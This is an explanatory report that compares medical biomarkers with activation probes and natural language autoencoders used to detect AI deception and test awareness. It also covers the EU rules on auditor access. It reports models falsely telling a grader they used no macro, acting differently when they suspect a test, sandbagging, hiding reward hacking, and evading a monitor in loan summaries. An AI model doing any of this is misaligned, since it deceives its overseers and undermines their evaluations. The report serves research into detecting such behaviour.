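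In a second memo, in July 2023, CMS proposed to drop its national restrictions. Doctors now needed to know whether a patient had amyloid before starting treatment, and might need a second scan to see whether treatment could stop. The restrictions ended that October, and regional Medicare contractors could then decide when to pay.

### A blood test checked against the scan

PET scans are expensive and expose patients to radiation, and the main alternative was a spinal tap. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's. It measures the ratio of two proteins, p-tau217 (a form of tau) and β-amyloid 1-42. This ratio correlates with the presence of amyloid plaques.

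The manufacturer, Fujirebio, checked its blood test against amyloid PET or spinal fluid results in 499 people with cognitive impairment, so it did not have to wait for autopsies. Those results showed plaques in 91.7% of people with a positive blood test and no plaques in 97.3% of people with a negative one.

These are predictive values, not sensitivity and specificity, so they depend on the base rate. If half of those with a clear result had plaques, the figures would imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a false-positive rate of about 9%. At those rates, if only 10% of the people tested had plaques, only about 55% of positive results would be correct. The FDA limited the test to patients aged 55 and over who come to a specialist clinic with symptoms, and specified that it is not for screening or for use on its own.

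The test also has two thresholds, and a result between them is indeterminate. Just under 20% of the patients had indeterminate results. The predictive values exclude these patients, so they overstate how often the test gives a definite result. But a doctor can send someone with an indeterminate result for a PET scan or a spinal tap. The government's polygraph examiners had no such second test for employees who failed.

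In August 2026 the FDA cleared a simpler test, developed by Roche with Eli Lilly, that measures only p-tau217. According to AJMC's *FDA Clears First Single-Biomarker Blood Test for Alzheimer* (2026), doctors can use it to rule amyloid in or out in adults aged 55 and over with signs or complaints of cognitive decline, and more than 4,500 American laboratories already have the machines to run it. Roche expects both family doctors and specialists to use it. Family doctors' patients are less likely to have amyloid plaques than memory-clinic patients, so a larger share of their positive results will probably be false.

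### Mapping the brain before surgery

Neurosurgeons routinely use functional MRI, although it failed as a test for depression and for lying. Before removing a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures, a surgeon may want to know which side of the brain the patient mainly uses for language, or how close the tumour is to the area that controls the hand. In the scanner, the patient alternates between rest and a simple task, such as thinking of words or tapping their fingers. The surgical team then looks for areas that become more active during the task.

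A surgical team only needs to know where the activity is in the patient's brain, so it does not have to compare the patient with anyone else. Tasks that produce the same response in everyone therefore work well for surgeons, although they are poor at telling psychiatric patients apart.

Doctors can also check the answer directly. In the Wada test, they inject an anaesthetic into an artery that supplies one side of the brain, which briefly disables that side. If the patient can no longer speak, that side is probably needed for language. During awake surgery, the surgeon can apply a small electric current to a spot on the brain's surface while the patient names pictures. If the patient stops or makes mistakes, the surgeon tries to leave that spot alone.

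These checks have shown that fMRI is sometimes wrong. Some areas become active during speech even though the patient doesn't need them to speak, and a tumour can disturb the local blood supply so that working tissue seems inactive. Surgeons therefore often use the scan for planning and rely on stimulation to decide where to cut. There is little randomised evidence that patients do better after fMRI mapping, so it reached routine use with weaker evidence of usefulness than Medicare required for amyloid PET.

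### An EEG aid that neurologists advised against

In July 2013 the FDA (2013) allowed NEBA Health to sell an EEG device to help diagnose ADHD. The device measures the ratio of slow theta waves to faster beta waves at one electrode on top of the head. Clinicians could use the result only in patients aged 6 to 17, and only after completing an ordinary evaluation, to support the diagnosis or a decision to test further.

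The decision rested on a study of 275 patients with attention or behaviour problems, according to ABC7 New York's *ADHD brain scan test to help diagnose ADHD in children* (2013). ADHD experts reviewed the results, and clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with the device than without it, as Potts reported in *New Brain Test Aids ADHD Diagnosis*. The experts were also judging from symptoms, so the study could not show that the EEG had detected anything about ADHD that a good clinical evaluation would miss. Helping ordinary clinicians agree with experts could still be worthwhile.

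Three years later, the American Academy of Neurology's *The Utility of EEG Theta/Beta Power Ratio in ADHD Diagnosis* (2016) advised clinicians not to use the ratio to confirm a diagnosis or to support further testing, except in research. Those were the two uses the FDA had permitted. The academy reaffirmed the advice in 2022.

Some of the academy's reasoning was harsh. In the two best studies, the EEG measures misclassified 19 of 185 participants, about 10%, and the academy considered any false-positive rate above 5% unacceptable. Amyloid PET has a specificity of 80% to 95%, so it would mostly fail that rule too. The academy's other objections were stronger. Drowsiness, medication and many neurological disorders can all increase theta waves, and a patient's result can change within minutes. Nobody had established what the ratio is in conditions that doctors might confuse with ADHD.

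The two sides also disagreed about the evidence for combining the EEG with a clinician's judgement. *Integration of an EEG biomarker with a clinician's ADHD evaluation* (Snyder, Rugino and colleagues, 2015) presented its study as Class I, the academy's highest standard. The academy found only one study of such a combination and rated it Class III, so the academy had very low confidence in the result.

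Studies before 2009 found large differences in the ratio between people with and without ADHD, but later studies and a meta-analysis did not, according to *How should child psychologists and psychiatrists interpret FDA device approval?*. That editorial uses the device to warn clinicians against treating permission to sell a test as scientific validation. The same caution applies to the Alzheimer's blood tests. When the FDA cleared the first one, it looked at how well the results agreed with PET scans and spinal fluid tests, and did not ask for a trial showing that taking the test left patients better off.

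### The FDA's qualification programme

The FDA's qualification programme for drug-development biomarkers began in 2007. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that by July 2025 the agency had accepted 61 projects and qualified only eight biomarkers, the last of them in 2018. Imaging accounted for 24 of the projects, but the only imaging biomarker to qualify was a measure of kidney volume, so no brain-imaging biomarker had qualified.

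The FDA qualified three more biomarkers in late 2025, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. That brought the total to 11, and another 63 projects were in development at the start of 2026. The total was still 11 at the end of July (Singh Deo, 2026, *FDA Updates DDT Metrics*).

Applicants first send a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the evidence itself. Collins and colleagues found these median times:

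| Step | Median time | FDA's target |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 6 months | 3 months |
| Applicant prepares the plan | 32 months | none |
| FDA reviews the plan | 14 months | 7 months |

Together these steps take a little over four years, though this total is rough because the medians come from different sets of projects. The applicant then still has to submit the full evidence. The FDA's database does not give the earlier dates for the biomarkers that succeeded, so nobody can use it to calculate the usual time to qualification.

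Most new biomarkers reach the FDA as part of an application for a particular drug, and the qualification programme offers no funding of its own, so the total of 11 is not a count of all the biomarkers that work. Collins and colleagues work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants the process reformed, but the FDA's own figures also show that few projects have finished.

### Which features the successes share

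Four features seem to separate the successful tests from the failures: an independent reference standard, a narrow context of use, a difference large enough to classify individuals, and a decision that depends on the result.

| Measurement | Independent standard | Narrow use | Large difference in individuals | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid PET | Autopsy | Yes | Yes | Whether to give an anti-amyloid drug |
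| p-tau217 blood tests | PET or spinal fluid | Yes | Yes | Whether to treat or test further |
| fMRI before surgery | Stimulation or the Wada test | Yes | Usually | Where and how to operate |
| EEG aid for ADHD | No, expert opinion | Yes | In early studies only | Unclear |
| MRI for depression | No, interview | No | No | None shown |
| fMRI lie detection | Only in the laboratory | No | Only in the laboratory | Whether to believe someone |

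A narrow context of use is not enough, because the ADHD device had the narrowest of all. A narrow context probably helps mainly by stopping people from using a good test where it doesn't work, such as using the first p-tau217 test in healthy people.

The history of amyloid PET suggests that it matters a great deal whether a decision depends on the biomarker's result. The scan was about as accurate in 2013 as in 2023, and the autopsy standard had not changed. Medicare changed its coverage policy mainly because doctors had gained a treatment that they should give only to people with plaques. Ten years of lobbying and the IDEAS results may have contributed, but the agency's own explanation was mostly about the drugs. Having a decision that depends on the result is still not enough, since doctors also acted on premature heartbeats, and the drugs they prescribed killed people.

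The reference standard is much harder to separate from the large difference, because all three successful tests had both, probably for the same reason. Plaques are physical objects that a tracer can stick to and a pathologist can see, so the scan and the autopsy measure nearly the same thing. Depression has no known equivalent to plaques. A better reference standard might reveal a large difference that today's diagnoses hide, or it might only confirm that the difference is small.

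Three successes are too few to settle this, and they had other advantages that the table leaves out, such as drug companies that needed a way to select patients. A test with an excellent reference standard but only a small difference between groups, or the reverse, would be more informative, but none of these six is a clean example of either.

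## What do activation monitors read, and who wants them in audits?

In laboratory tests, some probes separate their two groups about as well as amyloid PET separates brains with plaques from brains without. Depression scans never came close to that. But probes can share another weakness of depression scans, the lack of a trustworthy reference standard, because developers build them entirely from labelled examples.

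### How to build a probe

Suppose a developer wants to know when a language model is being deceptive. She collects text examples she can label honest or deceptive and runs each one through the model. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each produces a list of 8,192 activations per token. She picks one layer and saves its activations.

Now imagine a tiny model whose lists have only three entries. Across the honest examples the entries average (1, 3, 2), and across the deceptive ones they average (3, 2, 2). The simplest way to fit a probe is to subtract the first average from the second, which gives the weights *w* = (2, −1, 0). The first entry tends to be higher in deceptive text, so it gets a positive weight, and the second tends to be lower, so it gets a negative one. The third doesn't differ, so it has no effect. Developers more often use logistic regression, which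 adjusts the weights until they predict the labels as well as possible, but the finished probe works in the same way:

token score = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *h* is the token's list of activations, and the dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The constant *b* only shifts the scale. Setting it to −1.5 gives a score of zero to a token exactly halfway between the two averages. A reply of three tokens might then score as follows:

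| Activations | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4) | 6 − 1 + 0 − 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 4 − 3 + 0 − 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 6 − 2 + 0 − 1.5 | 2.5 |

The average for the reply is about 1.8. To choose a threshold, the developer scores many honest replies and finds the value that only 1% of them exceed. If that value is 1, this reply triggers an alarm. She also has to decide what happens next. The system might block the reply, have a more expensive model check it, or send it to a person.

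Averaging makes the score steadier, but it can hide a short lie in a long reply. If the same three tokens appeared among 97 others that each scored −1.5, the average would be about −1.4 and the monitor would raise no alarm. The developer could use the highest token score instead, but then a single odd token in an honest reply could cause a false alarm.

Probes take very little compute to run. The model already computes the activations, so a probe on Llama-3.3-70B adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 70 billion.

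The weights depend on the quality of the examples. Suppose the third entry tracks whether a text is about money, and most of the deceptive examples involve fraud. Its average in those examples might then be 5 instead of 2, giving it a weight of 3, the largest of the three. The monitor would mostly detect financial text, much as a brain-scan model can learn to recognise which hospital a patient came from.

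### A probe for deception

The leading attempt to detect deception with a probe comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B simple true statements, each placed once after an instruction to speak as an honest person and once after an instruction to speak as a dishonest one. Because the statement was the same both times, the probe could not learn the label from its wording. The team fitted a logistic regression to the activations at layer 22 and averaged the scores over each reply. As a second training set, they tried replies from simple role-playing scenarios.

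They then tested the probe in situations very different from the training statements. In one, the model plays a stock trader who acts on an illegal tip and hides this from a manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety test. Its AUROC for telling deceptive replies from honest ones ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They set a threshold that only 1% of ordinary chat replies, unrelated to deception, would exceed. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

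If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a gap of about *d* = 2.5, and 0.999 to about 4.4. The gap for amyloid PET was about 2.6. A probe trained on plain statements worked in the trading scenario, which is also encouraging, because a probe that had only learned some quirk of the training set would probably have failed there.

The 1% false-positive rate was measured on ordinary chat, which is an easy comparison because a request for a recipe differs from a report on an illegal trade in many ways besides honesty. Psychiatric researchers had a similar problem when they compared patients with healthy volunteers rather than people with other disorders. Honest replies in the same scenario are a harder comparison. On the bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only about 56% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that wrongly flagged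 1% of the honest ones.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called probes promising for future monitoring systems but judged that they did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception. They had tested one model in a handful of scenarios, most of which researchers had designed to produce deception, much as the brain-scan studies of lying had relied on staged lies.

### Translating activations into text

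A developer has to decide what to look for before she can build a probe. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, avoids this by turning activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a short description. The second copy attempts to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers trained both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible. If it is close, the description must contain much of the information in the activations.

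They measured the quality of a reconstruction as the share of variation it explains:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. The team first trained the copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

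Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the descriptions are true. For example, the two copies could have developed a private code that only looks like English. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so a private code is unlikely.

In a more direct test, the researchers edited a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". This test is more like stimulating a spot on the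 brain than reading a scan, because it shows that the information affects what the model does, while a probe's score alone shows only that the information is there.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, when the model was reading about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of such errors did not fall with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They found this by checking the descriptions against the text, but they had no similar way to check statements about what the model suspected or intended.

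### What the translations found before release

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model had sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the auditors to suspect a fault in the training data. They searched the data and found independent confirmation in questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

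A later audit examined Claude Mythos Preview, which had used a macro in a script after being told not to and had added a line to the script stating that it had used none. The model's written output gave no reason for the line, but the descriptions referred to misleading the grader.

The auditors also wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could recognize a test without saying so. In one well-known test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

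Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model check their descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was in a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions did. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test.

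With 50 chances per transcript, false positives are a serious concern, as they were with thousands of voxels. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. As a null control, the team ran the same analysis on 50 real coding sessions from inside Anthropic. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing tests. This is reassuring, but with only 50 sessions the true flag rate could be as high as about 14%.

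Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether their measure moved in the right direction. When they added an internal pattern associated with testing to the model's activations, measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the pattern. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

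These results are fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something real. They don't show how much awareness it misses, and the blackmail test suggests that it can miss a lot. That was the only evaluation in which Opus 4.6 often wrote that it suspected a test, so the researchers could check the measure against what the model wrote. The measure found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. One reason is that it sampled only 50 tokens from a reply thousands of tokens long, but it found no sign of suspicion even in the tokens right next to the written suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

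They had a firmer standard in an auditing exercise with a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward system and to hide this. AI agents had to find the hidden motive, and those with the new tool could do so without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the result depended on which layer the tool read. A version that read a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

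Natural language autoencoders are also much slower than probes. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the tool is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts of a longer transcript to examine.

### Current use

AI companies already use activation monitors outside the laboratory. Google runs probes that look for misuse of Gemini. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now has monitors in production built on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Surgeons are similarly cautious with functional MRI.

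Anthropic's interpretability team used to mainly want a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey says the team has moved towards research that could help with safety within 18 months, partly because companies may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

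### Why a model's behaviour in tests may mislead

The main argument for looking inside models is that they may behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with the audit-research group AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Researchers edited the model's written reasoning to add or remove passages in which it suspected a test, and then measured how often it took covert actions:

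| Change to the written reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a test removed | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Suspicion of a test inserted | 24.5% | 18.6% |

o3 misbehaved more when it did not think about being tested, so an auditor who relied on its test results would have underestimated its misbehavior. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the model's reasoning directly instead of noting a correlation. But it supports letting auditors read and edit a model's reasoning, which doesn't require access to activations.

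The case for reading activations depends on models recognising tests without saying so in their text. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with testing in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An auditor with access only to the text would have missed both results.

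Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume a model always knows it is being tested and that this materially affects every result. These figures fall well short of showing that, though assuming it may be a sensible precaution. The paper also argues that developers would find it harder to train away a signal in the activations than one in the outputs, but it reports no experiment comparing the two. Even if outputs are misleading, it doesn't follow that activations are reliable. Clinicians who defended psychiatric brain scans made a similar mistake when they treated the flaws of symptom-based diagnosis as evidence for the scans.

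### The campaign for deeper access

Researchers were calling for auditors to have more access to models before test awareness became a major concern. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reported that outside auditors of the leading commercial models generally had only black-box access at the time, meaning they could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. Testing of this kind can show that a model sometimes gives harmful replies, but it can't prove that a model never will. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations, and can train the model further.

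Probes play a small part in Casper and colleagues' case. Casper and colleagues put at least as much emphasis on finding prompts that break a model's safeguards, which is much more efficient with access to its internals, and on using further training to bring out dangerous abilities that a developer has only suppressed. In their main example of a probe, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users by tailoring its answers to their politics. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence against such tailoring than many neutral answers.

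This is right in principle, but the "no classifier" condition is hard to meet. A linear probe can fail because the information is in another layer or because no weighted sum of the activation entries captures it. The natural language autoencoder that read the wrong layer in the auditing exercise missed a motive that was present.

Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, since a leak could expose trade secrets or let criminals misuse the model. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the model, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They acknowledge that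 this takes care, because some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct parts of the model.

Apollo Research now wants outside evaluators to receive a model's activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that it knows it is being tested or is deliberately underperforming. It also wants them to have the same kinds of access as a company's internal testers, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it tests models for the leading AI companies and would get this access itself. That is no reason to dismiss its evidence, much of which comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models.

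The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, made a similar case to the European Commission in April 2026. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the Commission's plan to give itself deep access to models. Uuk cited a 2025 test of o3 in which the evaluation group METR warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance. The institute also wanted the Commission to be able to examine versions of a model without its safety measures, because testing only the finished product could miss what the model can do.

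### What the European rules say

The European Commission adopted the final rules in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights, the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The article on access does not use the word "activations", but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and record its activations. The article also does not explicitly mention versions without safety measures, which Uuk had asked for, though a demand for employee-level access could presumably cover them.

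The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This gives companies a strong incentive to sign. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could enforce the underlying obligations from 2 August 2026.

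The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations". Another clause extends adequate access to independent outside evaluators. Companies don't need outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" are very open to interpretation, so Apollo Research wants official guidance on what they mean.

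Access to activations is different from a duty to monitor them. An evaluator with access can look for problems during a test lasting a few weeks, while a monitor runs whenever the model does. The European rules provide for the first but do not require the second:

| Provision | Access to activations | Duty to run an activation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Code, evaluation teams (Appendix 3.4) | "As appropriate" | No |
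| Code, outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | As part of "adequate" access | No |
| Code, checks after release (Measure 3.5) | Not mentioned | No |
| Code, safety measures (Measure 5.1) | Not mentioned | No |
| Regulation 2026/1755 (Article 2) | The Commission may demand it | No |

The Code's examples of safety measures include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and making its written reasoning more transparent. The list is open-ended, so a company could also choose an activation monitor. The company would then have to assess how well the monitor worked, including against people trying to defeat it, and describe its limitations to the EU's AI Office.

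California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and neither specifies a particular kind of monitor. As of early December 2026, no law appears to require an AI company to run an activation monitor, although some researchers want companies to include probe thresholds in their submissions to regulators.

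## Can anyone label an AI's deception well enough to test a detector?

To test a deception probe, researchers need replies they know are deceptive and others they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has good enough examples of the kind of deception that worries people most. They work at Google DeepMind and would like detectors to succeed. Chughtai also helped build Apollo Research's probe, which had looked very accurate on a model playing a dishonest stock trader.

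Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A false answer may just be a mistake, so whoever labels a reply has to work out what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues treat such terms practically, so a model counts as believing something to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This works well for a dog eyeing an unattended plate, because everyone knows the dog wants food and can infer the rest. People are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so one reply may fit several combinations of beliefs and goals.

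### Reflex or strategy

An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. The AI systems people worry about would deceive as the poker player does, so a test of a detector needs examples of deception intended to change what someone thinks.

It is often hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive or acting out of habit. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing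 harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow. If a probe doesn't flag these summaries, nobody can tell whether it missed a deception or correctly ignored a habit.

Psychiatric diagnoses have a similar weakness, since people with the same symptoms may have different illnesses. But researchers can change what they tell a model about its audience and run it again, while a psychiatrist can't rerun a patient's life with one detail changed. If the loan model were planning, it should stop disguising its reasons when told that nobody is checking for them, but a habit would probably continue.

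### Playing a part

Developers train most chatbots to be honest, so researchers usually get them to deceive by putting them in a story. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a large set of such scenarios, measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether everything is safe after a security incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the model also described its rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as if it were writing a thriller, so it may have been writing lines for a character who lies rather than trying to deceive anyone.

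Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these. It often answered that an AI safety researcher would, but rarely gave that answer for prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in the stock-trader scenario. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer benchmark for AI agents, also uses fictional settings.

This is very close to the problem with instructed lies in a brain scanner, where the volunteers knew that the experimenter had approved the lie. But a volunteer has beliefs of his own and would presumably drop the act if someone were about to get hurt. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* doubts that the same is true of language models. The honest assistant may be only the role that training has made most likely, so it would mean little to say that a model is "just" playing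 a different one. The commenter thinks safety depends on whether the model would drop the role when the stakes were real.

That seems right. A model that plays a dishonest trader with real money does real damage, and its operators would want to know about it. But researchers would have a harder test to build, because they would have to convince the model that the stakes were real when they weren't.

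### Lying or believing something else

Researchers often ask a model a question in a neutral setting and treat the answer as its belief. If it gives a different answer under pressure, they label that answer a lie. This assumes that changing the prompt did not change the model's belief.

To show that an apparent lie may not be one, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. To check whether it was role-playing, they told it that it could stop and asked it about itself. Gemini almost always dropped the characters it played in MASK when asked this way. It also dropped the Qwen identity if the instructions had told it to "pretend". But when the instructions simply said it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed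 about itself, so its answer was honest.

Semrau's expert had conceded something similar about his scan, which could show only whether a person believed what he was saying. But a person usually needs a long time to talk himself into a false belief about his own past, while a single sentence may be enough to give a model a false belief. The scanner experiments also had an advantage because Kozel's team knew that each volunteer remembered whether he had taken the ring or the watch, whereas nobody can assume they know what a model believes.

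### How often the labels change

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed how unreliable such labels can be. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings designed to make models lie, and compared what the models said under pressure with what they said when asked neutrally. When GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate examples with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% for one type, in which a model judges a text differently when it appears to be the model's own.

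Many of the original labels for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, were probably wrong because models sometimes change their answers at random. The original method counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy, even though some answers also moved away from it at random. GPT-5's review was not fully reliable either. It agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, and the annotator checked ten or fewer of each type.

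Wrong labels limit how good anyone can show a detector to be. Suppose that 2% of the replies labelled honest are really deceptive, and that a detector catches 90% of deceptive replies but flags only 0.1% of honest ones. Its measured false-positive rate would be:

(0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 1.9%

That is about 19 times the true rate. To confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1%, researchers would need far fewer than one mislabelled reply per thousand.

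### Labelling what the model said

Researchers could label falsehood instead of intent. One researcher who commented on the LessWrong post argues that, for many factual statements, experiments can establish whether a model believes them. He has made slow progress on lie detection for the reasons Smith and colleagues give, but he still thinks it is tractable. Smith and colleagues agree that false statements are easier to collect than strategic deception. However, they want to exclude honest mistakes, which requires showing that the model knew a statement was false, and role-play and changed beliefs again make this harder.

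The choice of label affects what a probe learns. Apollo Research trained its main probe on the same statements under honest and dishonest instructions, so the labels described the intent that each instruction was supposed to create. Other researchers train truth probes on true and false statements, so the labels describe whether each statement is true.

A content label may still depend on the surrounding text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI salesperson who assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. In one version the AI's instructions confirm this, while in the other they state that the shirt is cotton and that the AI will earn a reward for selling it. The reply is the same in both versions, but anyone who reads the instructions can see where it is false.

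In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, whatever its current character believes. They had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers to questions that the ordinary assistant got right. The labels don't show what a model "really" believes while playing a flat-earther, but other people can check them, and a false answer can mislead a user whether or not the model was acting.

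They then tested existing probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Apollo's instruction-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.86 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. A probe could do well on that test just by detecting the characters' instructions. When both kinds of answer followed the same instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

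Another of their tests suggests why. In it, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule, while the wrong answer followed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.17, so it mostly rated the wrong answers as more honest than the correct ones. Instructed lies in the scanner had raised the same worry, but here the researchers could fix the problem by training a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions called for a wrong answer. The new probe reached 0.976 on the test with identical instructions. This result is impressive for content labels, but it covers only well-known facts, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading cues remain.

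### Misleading without saying anything false

A perfect detector of false statements would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes an American perjury case in which a lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. His answer was true and wasn't perjury, but it hid that he had also had accounts of his own.

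Berger tested whether small language models could deceive without lying when told to. He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and a true but misleading one. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected by chance.

He then trained truth probes on a separate set of true and false statements and ran them on all three kinds of answer. Each probe had two versions, one trained on the bare statements and the other on the same statements presented as answers to questions.

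| Model and training text | False answers flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

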